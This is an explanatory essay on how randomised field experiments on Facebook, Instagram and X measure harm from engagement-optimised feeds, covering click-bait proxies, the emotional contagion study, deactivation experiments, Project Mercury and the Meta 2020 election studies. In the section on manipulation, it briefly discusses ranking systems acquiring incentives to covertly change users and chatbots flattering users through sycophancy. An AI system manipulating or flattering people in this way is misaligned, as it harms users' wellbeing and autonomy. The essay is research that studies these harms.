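# What field experiments on social media platforms teach about detecting harm from optimised AI systems

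## How platform experiments work and why optimised systems call for them

A field experiment on a social media platform randomly assigns people to conditions while they use the service in daily life. For example, one group might keep its usual feed while another gets a feed ranked by a different rule, and researchers then compare what the two groups do, feel or believe. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Companies use these experiments mainly to decide on product changes, and academic researchers now use the same method to test whether the product harms people.

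The object of study is usually the algorithmic feed: posts that a system chooses and orders, after training largely to predict engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. The plainer alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. On X (formerly Twitter), as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe the company's 2025 code, opening the main timeline sets off a search for some 1,700 candidate posts, and models then predict how the user will engage with each one. X (2026) gives the ranking formula in its own documentation:

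Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The actions include likes, replies, reposts and clicks. Blocks and reports carry negative weights. The formula has no term for whether the user ends up better off.

### How a feed that learns from clicks can do harm

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its users or designers want, such as clicks in a feed that learns from clicks alone. Suppose two posts in that feed link to similar articles, but only the first post's headline states what the article found. Some readers have to click the second headline to learn that they don't care about the article, so it gets, say, eight clicks per hundred viewers while the first gets five. The system learns that headlines that withhold the finding predict clicks, and it ranks those posts higher. Publishers see which posts do well and write more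 like them, so the feed wastes more of readers' time even though nobody decided that it should.

This is roughly what happened at Facebook. In *News Feed FYI*, the company's own account, El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained that "click-bait" posts drew many clicks and therefore reached more people and ranked higher, although people in a survey preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. Facebook responded by also measuring whether people came straight back after clicking, and how often they discussed or shared what they had clicked on. These are better proxies for what people value, but they are still imperfect. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation. Retraining can entrench the error, because the new training data come from users whose choices the old system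 had already shaped. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company can have this problem even if it isn't greedy and cares about its users. They compare the platform to a party host who kindly refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The impulsive side moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. In all other cases the forward-looking side decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to visit the platform at all.

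Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose a user gets value from five posts on average before having had enough, and each is worth 1.5 units, against 1 unit for the next best use of the time. A user who leaves at that point gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. Let *p* be the probability that a post hooks the user's impulsive side. The user then reads *p*/(1 − *p*) further posts on average, each worth nothing and taking time that would have been worth 1 unit elsewhere. With *p* at one half, the session grows to six posts and the gain falls to 1.5. With *p* at two thirds, the session reaches seven posts and the gain is 0.5. At three quarters the gain turns negative, and the user's forward-looking side stops visiting. Until then, the platform sees only longer sessions. Better posts can also lengthen sessions while making users happier, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone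 whether users are better off.

### Why usage data cannot reveal the harm

Even with full records of who used the feed, and how much, an outsider could neither establish nor rule out harm from those records alone. If heavy users are unhappier than light users, the feed may have made them so, but unhappy people may also turn to the feed more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both the unhappiness and the free time. *Longitudinal associations between problematic social media use and depressive symptoms* (Raudsepp and Kais, 2019) surveyed 397 adolescent girls three times. Depressive symptoms at the start predicted later changes in problematic use, but problematic use at the start did not predict later changes in symptoms. *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?*, a review that favours the view that symptoms lead to use, acknowledges that following people over time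 establishes the order of events but does not by itself establish cause.

Apart from users' own choices, a further difficulty is that the system shows each person what it predicts that person will respond to. Two people who saw different posts therefore already differed in ways that the system had detected but an analyst may not know about.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, measured how much this distorts estimates of an ad's effect, using 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. They set aside the randomised control groups and tried to recover the true effects by comparing users who had seen an ad with similar users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features per user. They measured lift, the percentage rise in an outcome that the ad causes. In the experiments, the median lift was 29% for early steps such as page views, 18% for steps such as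 adding an item to a basket, and 5% for late steps such as purchases. The better of the two statistical methods they tried gave 83%, 58% and 24%. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models, since platforms typically do not keep the records of each ad auction that an analyst would need to correct for the selection. The study covered ads and purchases rather than posts and moods, but a feed selects in much the same way, and an auditor (a person or body outside the developer who tests a system's effects) would rarely have data as rich as these.

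### Random assignment, with a small example

Each person has two possible outcomes, their satisfaction with the click-trained feed and their satisfaction with the alternative. Researchers can observe only one of them. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the two across the people studied, and random assignment lets researchers estimate it. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the groups will be alike on average in mood, habits and whatever the system has inferred about them. Chance differences remain but shrink as the groups grow.

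Suppose 1,000 people use the click-trained feed and 1,000 use a chronological one. After six weeks, they rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The click group averages 6.3 and the chronological group 6.5, a difference of −0.2 points. Researchers usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. If the SD is 2 points, the effect is −0.1 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

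Now suppose that 200 people in the click group switched back to the chronological feed in the first week. Dropping them from the analysis would be a mistake, because they may have disliked the click group's feed more than the people who stayed. The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied, so it stays at −0.2 points. If assignment had no effect on the 200, and nobody in the other group switched, then the 800 who stayed account for the whole difference, and the effect among them is −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25 points, or −0.125 SD. The gap between the two figures can matter in practice, since only 77% of the people in the test groups in Gordon and colleagues' experiments saw the ad.

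An average also doesn't show how the effect varies between people, which matters when looking for manipulation. The −0.1 SD in the example could mean that everyone lost 0.1 SD, or that one person in ten lost a full SD and the rest lost nothing.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 Twitter users rate the first ten posts from their algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. Users wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD, but overall they liked its choices very slightly more, by 0.06 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent, so this proxy conflicted with users' stated wishes for political posts but hardly at all for other posts. The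 survey measured reactions to single posts, and a lasting change in a person is much harder to produce.

Four more terms recur in this literature.

- **Control condition:** what the comparison group experiences. Every effect is relative to it, and a feed that looks harmful beside a chronological one may look harmless beside a rival's algorithm.
- **Expectation effect:** a change in answers that arises because participants know or guess what the study is testing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that merely asking people whether an AI system changed them can predispose them to say yes.
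- **Interference:** one person's treatment changing another person's outcome. If ranking by engagement teaches people to write angrier posts, the control group reads those posts too, and the comparison misses that part of the harm.
- **Holdout:** a randomly chosen group that the company keeps on an older or unoptimised version for a long period.

An experiment at Facebook shows why a long test period can matter. The company gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking left out some quality terms, including those against click-bait. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and at Netflix the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.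 Those comparisons used business metrics, so we can learn little from them about how long an effect on mood or belief takes to appear.

### What manipulation can mean for a system without clear intentions

Manipulation is influence through covert or exploitative means rather than through giving people good reasons. We usually think of a human manipulator as having a purpose, but it is unclear what would count as a purpose in a ranking model. Carroll and colleagues address this by separating four things that definitions of manipulation tend to conflate: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

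A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, though it won't necessarily act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A feed trained to maximise clicks over many months has such a path, because a user with a new habit will click more later. A feed trained only on the next click has a weaker incentive, though the company may restore it by repeatedly retuning the system towards whatever raises profit.

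Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. That warning seems right, since a person can recognise flattery, such as a chatbot's sycophancy, and still give in to it. This is why the definition above also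 covers exploitative means.

An action *harms* someone if they would have been better off without it. To identify harm, somebody has to choose a baseline, because people change anyway. They also have to decide which changes count as bad, because a news feed that keeps its readers informed is supposed to change their beliefs.

An outcome experiment gives the most direct evidence of harm, because the difference between the treatment and control groups shows what the system caused on average. It is easy to say whether a change in loneliness is a harm, but much harder for a shift in political opinion. The experiment cannot show incentives. To identify those, researchers need to know how the company trained the system, and published code may not be enough. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the code X released depends on models, settings or services missing from the release. The experiment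 cannot show intent either, so researchers have to test the system itself. It can provide some evidence of covertness. Researchers can ask participants what they noticed, though the questions may lead them, or they can randomise who is told about the tactic and see whether the effect is smaller among those who know.

An experiment can show that a feed harms people without showing that it manipulates them, since a feed can make people miserable simply by keeping them up at night. A system may also be harmful even if the experiment finds no average effect, because it could have pushed some users one way and others the opposite way.

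### The emotional contagion experiment

The public argument over such studies began with one that measured a very small effect. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported an experiment on 689,003 users of the site. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from these users' feeds without their knowledge. In one arm, each friend's post with at least one positive word had a chance of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. That chance was between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The other arm treated posts with negative words the same way.

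Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so removing a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts from a feed as removing a tenth of the negative ones. Each treatment group therefore had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

The experiment measured the share of emotional words in people's own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, their positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD, and their negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the pattern reversed. Kramer and colleagues read this as emotion spreading from person to person, and argued that even an effect of 0.001 SD would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study against its critics in *In defense of Facebook* (2014),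 but doubted that it had shown anyone feeling different. A few people adjusting their tone to match their friends' would be enough to produce effects this small. His doubt is hard to answer because the researchers only counted words and didn't ask people how they felt.

The public objected even though the effect was small. *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) reported Facebook's position that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. It also reported an apology from Kramer, who said the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company,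 had no obligation to follow the federal rules on consent, but expressed concern that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Facebook's ordinary ranking also decided what people saw. By Goel's account, it showed around 300 of the about 1,500 items available at a typical log-in. The experiment differed in that researchers measured the emotional effect and published it. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the outcry may have helped bring about an ethical review process for research at Facebook. It also reports a worry that companies kept running such experiments and only stopped talking about them.

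## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments make a much larger change than the emotional contagion experiment, which removed some posts from people's feeds and counted the words they wrote. Researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a set time, then ask them and a control group how they feel and what they know. The method doesn't need the platform's cooperation, because users can deactivate their own accounts. Economists ran the first large study of this kind on Facebook in 2018 and a much larger one in 2020, this time with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

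### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks around the end of the 2018 midterm campaign. They recruited participants through Facebook ads for a study of "internet browsing", so that the ads wouldn't attract people who already had a view on quitting. About 1.9 million people saw the ads, and 2,743 stayed in the study long enough to be offered money.

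Each participant named the smallest sum for which they would stay off Facebook for four weeks. A computer then offered $102 to about a third of them and $0 to nearly all the rest. Anyone who had named less than their offer received the full offer for deactivating. Participants had no reason to lie about their price, since it affected only whether they got the deal, not how much they were paid.

This procedure also made the comparison fair. People who will leave Facebook for $102 probably differ from people who won't, and the stated prices showed who was willing in both groups. The researchers compared 580 willing people who were offered the $102 with 1,081 willing people who, by chance, were not. To check compliance, they looked up each participant's public profile page, which is visible only while the account is active. The treatment group's accounts were inactive on 90% of checks, compared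 with 2% for the control group.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and the treatment group's well-being index improved by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction (0.12 SD) and anxiety (0.10 SD) improved most. Participants also answered daily text messages about how they felt at that moment. Those answers improved by only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The evidence that people felt better from day to day is therefore weaker than the evidence that they looked back on the month more favourably.

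The treatment group also spent 15% less time on news, and its index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. On a ten-question quiz, that meant an average score of about 7.12 instead of 7.26. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD, mostly because people saw less news that favoured their own side and held less partisan views on issues. Hostility towards the other party did not fall significantly.

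Many people also used Facebook less after the payments stopped. About a month later, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 23%. But among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the drop was only 8% and not statistically significant, so the self-reports may exaggerate the drop. Account checks, which don't depend on memory, showed that 5% of the treatment group were still off Facebook nine weeks after the experiment, compared with 2.5% of the control group.

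Participants knew whether they had left Facebook, so their expectations could explain some of the gain in well-being. Allcott and colleagues asked them whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. In both groups, 62% thought there was none or weren't sure. The effects were no different among people who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad. This is decent evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, but they may still have expected to feel better without Facebook and judged their month accordingly.

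### The 2020 experiments, step by step

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, two of the economists behind the 2018 study, then led a pair of experiments before the 2020 US presidential election, in partnership with Meta's researchers and other academics. The political results came first, from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. The results on mood followed a year later, from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The two experiments ran in parallel and had the same design:

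1. From 31 August to 12 September 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users.
2. People who were willing to deactivate for $25 a week took a first survey. The main samples consisted of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 27% of each sample to a deactivation group, which would earn $150 for staying away for six weeks. The other 73% formed the control group and would earn $25 for staying away for one week. The control group was larger because its members cost less.
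4. On 23 September, Meta began deactivating the accounts of both groups. It restored the control group's accounts a week later and the deactivation group's on 4 November, the day after the election.
5. Between 4 and 18 November, participants took the final survey.

People in the control group were also paid to leave, but for one week instead of six, so that both groups would go through deactivation and think of themselves as taking part in a study about quitting. Otherwise, the groups might have dropped out at different rates or answered differently for reasons unrelated to life without Facebook. With this design, the groups differed only in the length of the break and the size of the payment. However, it meant that the experiments measured the effect of five extra weeks away rather than six weeks against none. The final survey asked about the previous four weeks, which did not include the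 control group's week away.

The control group's week off reduces expectation effects but can't remove them, because someone who believes a break from Facebook is good for them will probably expect more from six weeks than from one. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that people's awareness of the experiment influenced their answers.

On a typical day during the five weeks, between 15% and 20% of the deactivation group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to allow for this, as in the earlier example of the 200 people who switched feeds. For Facebook, they divided the difference by 0.871, so the headline effect of 0.060 SD corresponds to an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.052 SD.

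### How people felt

The survey asked how much of the time people had felt happy, depressed and anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". Allcott and colleagues averaged the three answers into an index of emotional state. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. On a bell curve, these effects would move the median user to the 52.4th and 51.6th percentiles, respectively. In both experiments, happiness improved the most and anxiety the least. The Facebook effect on happiness is equivalent to about 5 people in 100 answering "often" instead of "sometimes".

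The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is less so. For Instagram, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if deactivation had no effect) was 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers were testing 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three (61 × 0.05) would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if deactivation affected none of them. To account for this, the researchers had committed in advance to a correction that produces a q-value, which is roughly the share of false positives to expect among results at least as strong as this one. The q-value was 0.002 for Facebook and 0.14 for Instagram, so the Instagram effect missed the threshold after correction.

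Someone who cared only about emotional state from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected p-value of 0.016. A second reason for caution is that, in both experiments, people in the deactivation group were about two percentage points more likely than those in the control group to finish the final survey. Under worst-case assumptions about who the extra respondents were, the Facebook effect on the index stayed above zero, but the Instagram effect did not.

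Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD after leaving Instagram (p = 0.002), a result that has attracted attention because it seems to fit public worries about Instagram and young women. The estimates for the other Instagram groups were less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On Facebook, by contrast, the effects were larger for people aged 35 and over. The researchers did not plan these subgroup comparisons in advance or correct them for the number of tests. A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another also don't show that the groups differ, and a direct test for differences among the four Instagram groups gave p = 0.062.

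The result for young women is a promising hypothesis that deserves an experiment designed to test it. It is worth waiting for a replication because an earlier subgroup finding was not clearly repeated in a larger study. In 2018, people who started out less happy seemed to gain more from leaving Facebook. The 2020 experiment had more than ten times as many people and found no significant difference of this kind.

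The average effect on well-being has held up better. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found slightly higher well-being among people who left Facebook. There is much less evidence from outside rich Western countries. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, a working paper from December 2025, describes pilots with 894 people in three countries and a planned global study.

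### What people knew and how they voted

The clearest political effect was on participation. Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political activity by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. Allcott and colleagues found that most of the Facebook drop came from posting about politics and signing petitions online, which is unsurprising because participants had lost a place to do both. Turnout hardly changed, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

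The overall knowledge index barely changed, but for Facebook it combined two effects that partly cancelled out. People who left Facebook got worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 SD. They also seemed to get better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 SD. For example, fewer of them believed that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. This second effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.13). A combined score could therefore miss manipulation by a system that informs people about some things and misleads them about others.

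Neither experiment found a significant effect on polarisation. For views on political issues, the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. The 2018 experiment had used the same method on Facebook two years earlier and found a reduction of 0.10 SD on a similar measure. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differed because political messages were everywhere during a presidential race, so leaving one platform had less effect, or because of the choice of issues.

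The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. The average was 0.026 lower among people who left Facebook, equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. The p-value was 0.015 and the q-value 0.076, so the effect narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. An effect of that size could decide a close election if it applied to the whole electorate, but one experiment with nearly 20,000 people was not enough to establish it.

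### What the same data would have shown without random assignment

Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without the experiment. They compared heavier and lighter users, adjusting for other differences, and separately tracked whether each person's mood changed with their use. Hundreds of studies of social media rely on methods like these. Compared with the experimental results, the estimates were "biased in unpredictable directions", and some had the wrong sign.

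The 2020 results suggest that an auditor can't correct correlational estimates of harm by scaling them down by a fixed factor. The 2018 data had suggested a simpler problem, in which correlations just exaggerate the harm. The correlation between Facebook use and well-being implied an effect of about 0.23 SD, while the experiment showed 0.09 SD for the same amount of use.

The correlational studies may capture harm that builds up over years, which a five-week experiment would miss. The 2018 text messages are slight evidence against this, since the effects showed no sign of growing over the four weeks. But four weeks is too short to settle whether a slower effect exists.

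### What a deactivation experiment measures

The experiment measures the combined effect of leaving Facebook and whatever people do instead. In 2018, participants reported watching more television alone and spending more time with friends and family. They also reported spending less time on other social media, which would make Facebook a complement to other apps rather than a substitute.

The 2020 experiments had better data, because more than a quarter of participants let the researchers record which apps they used on their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. About three quarters of the 37 minutes went to other apps, including 4 minutes to Instagram. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, and their total app time did not change significantly. The difference may be partly because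 the pandemic left people with less to do offline in 2020, but it also suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on people's memories of how they spent their time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's time on Facebook lowers their well-being by 0.1 SD compared with spending it offline, and that the same time on any other app does equal damage. Someone who leaves Facebook and moves three quarters of that time to other apps gains only 0.025 SD, and someone who moves all of it gains nothing. The experiment would correctly show that leaving only Facebook makes little difference, but it would not show that Facebook is harmless. The small Instagram effect may have the same explanation, since people mostly moved their time to other apps.

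The bigger limitation for studying optimised systems is that deactivation removes the feed's ranking along with friends' posts, groups, event invitations, notifications and ads. An improvement of 0.06 SD could come from escaping a feed whose ranking had been optimised in a way that provokes people, or from no longer seeing other people's holidays, which a chronological feed would show too. These experiments can't separate the two effects, so a company can't use them to work out what to change.

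These experiments offer a few hints about mechanisms. Leaving Instagram didn't reduce total app time, so any benefit probably didn't come from spending more time with friends in person. Less stress from election posts could also explain a benefit, but politically engaged users did not gain significantly more than others. To find out whether the optimisation target is responsible, researchers have to keep people on the service and change how it ranks posts.

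The results also apply to one person leaving while their friends stay. One participant in 2018, a self-described introvert, disliked the break because it cut them off from people they liked. If everyone left, those friends might be easier to reach elsewhere or harder to find. The experiments don't cover the people most attached to the service either. Less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 experiments, and in 2018 about 39% of those who received an offer wanted at least $102 to leave.

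### Why heavy use does not prove benefit

People want a lot of money to give up Facebook, which is an obvious objection to the claim that it makes them slightly unhappier. In 2018, the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. After Allcott and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble US users, the mean was $180, or $31 billion across 172 million people. Economists often treat a sum like this as the value people get from a service.

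That only works if people know what is good for them and act on it. About 80% of the people who left for four weeks said it had been good for them, and leaving lowered the price they would ask to stay off for another four weeks by up to 14%. So people had somewhat overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. But the drop in price was modest, and most of them went back. Some may reasonably value staying in touch or keeping up with the news more than a small gain in mood.

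*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested how self-control affects social media use. The researchers paid some participants to cut down for a limited period, and these people continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. They gave other participants a tool for limiting their own future screen time. These participants used it to cut down substantially, though people with perfect self-control would have no need for it. The researchers then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause about 31% of social media use.

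Someone who spends an hour a day on social media would rather not have spent about 19 of those minutes. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The 31% is estimated from a model, not measured directly, and it attributes less than a third of use to self-control problems. It also doesn't show that the unwanted minutes make people depressed. But it means that neither heavy use nor a high price proves that users benefit.

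### Project Mercury

Meta also ran a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a lawsuit that US school districts brought against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The districts' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) to argue that the case should go to trial, and they selected the internal Meta documents it presents.

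According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), plaintiffs suing Meta quote internal documents as saying that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by negative media coverage of the company. They also allege that one staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and that another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the conduct of tobacco companies. They further allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

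Meta disputes this account. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that, according to Meta spokesman Andy Stone, the company designed the study to overcome expectation effects and ran a pilot first to see whether its efforts would work. Stone said the study ended because they did not. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said public deactivation studies show the same thing, and that none of this shows the actual effect of using the platform.

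The objection is serious, and it applies to every experiment in which people know that they have left, including the 2020 experiments that Meta's own researchers co-wrote. But the pattern Stone describes could also arise because people who thought Facebook was bad for them were right. Similarly, in the 2018 experiment, participants who liked Facebook more at the outset were less likely to say that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues took this as a sign that people have some intuition about how they will find leaving. A link between beliefs and outcomes therefore does not show that the beliefs produced the outcomes. To judge whether the pilot failed, an outsider would need its data, including what participants expected before they stopped.

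If the plaintiffs describe the results accurately, the one-week pilot found less depression and anxiety, which would agree in direction with the experiments of 2018 and 2020. The alleged effect on social comparison would add more to the published evidence, because neither experiment's well-being index measured it. The allegation that Meta stopped the work because it disliked the results concerns the company's conduct more than the effects of Facebook.

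Meta and the other companies settled the first school district case due for trial before a jury decided these questions, according to Motley Rice, a law firm for the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) had allowed the case to proceed but did not find that the allegations were true. The court's docket shows that some of the Meta exhibits to the brief became partly public in March 2026. In a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping such work private, arguing that if the company published its user research, people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

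## Changing the Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election

The partnership behind the 2020 deactivation experiments also ran three experiments that kept people on the service but changed their feeds. These test more directly whether the ranking does the harm, a question that deactivation leaves open. For three months around the presidential election, some volunteers got a chronological feed, some got a feed without reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from friends and pages that shared their political leaning. All three changes greatly altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarisation.

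Researchers still disagree about what this result means. Meta held the data and was making emergency changes to Facebook while the experiments ran.

### Who paid, who designed and who could say no

In early 2020, Meta's researchers approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics work with platform data. Two of its committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, recruited a team of 17 academics, including themselves. A supplement to one of the project's later papers, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), describes who did what.

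| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Paying | Meta. The academics took no money or other support for taking part. |
| Choosing the academics | Stroud and Tucker. Meta had no say. |
| Designing the studies | Both sides. Named academics had the final word on each plan, and the team registered the plans in advance. |
| Collecting data | Meta recorded behaviour on the platforms. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. |
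| Running the analysis | Mostly Meta's researchers. The academics checked code, watched over shared screens and, where possible, repeated analyses on Meta's secure system. |
| Writing | The academics, who had the final word on the text. |
| Vetoing | Meta could reject a design on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. It could not block a paper because of its findings, but could ask for changes to protect confidential information or meet legal obligations. |

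González-Bailón and colleagues list two changes Meta requested to their paper, both small corrections to how it described Meta's data and policies.

The academics took no money for this project, but most had earlier ties to Meta. Nine of the 17 declared direct research funding from the company, and 16 had attended a Meta event where it paid for food, travel or lodging. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds industry ties in half of the social media research in top journals, and most of those papers don't disclose them, though this team did. The study also links such ties to less attention to the effects of platform-scale features, but these experiments don't fit that pattern because they tested the feed itself.

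### "Independence by permission"

The team also appointed an observer whom Meta did not pay, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), published in *Science*, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for future work, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

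Several things led Wagner to this view. The academics never had raw data on individual users, because Meta would have given it only to people on its payroll and they had chosen not to be paid by Meta. Meta let them switch off or reorder parts of the existing feed, but not test new kinds of ranking. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these papers to be the least likely to show large effects. That order had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish, but it meant that the first headlines were about null results.

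In another episode, one team asked for data on who follows whom and understood Meta's answer to be no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that a different paper in the project was using a form of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

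Andrew Guess of Princeton, who led two of the three feed experiments, takes a more favourable view. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), he calls the project "a successful model" for producing credible evidence while protecting users' privacy, and points out that the relevant data are held inside the platforms, where outsiders can't get at them. Wagner agrees that the evidence is credible and that the academics could not have got it any other way in 2020. He and Guess disagree about whether other researchers should accept the same terms. Wagner's argument holds even if nobody at Meta tampered with a result, because a company can influence what the public learns just by deciding which feeds to test and which questions to answer in full.

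### The three experiments

All three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and in each the control group kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 1.3% of them consented.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Main changes in what people saw on Facebook |
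|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Untrustworthy sources up 69%, political content up 15%, uncivil posts down 43% |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31% |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of views |

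**Chronological feed.** *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of ranking. The volunteers were already heavy users. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people in the control group spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user in the US, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer reports that they also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

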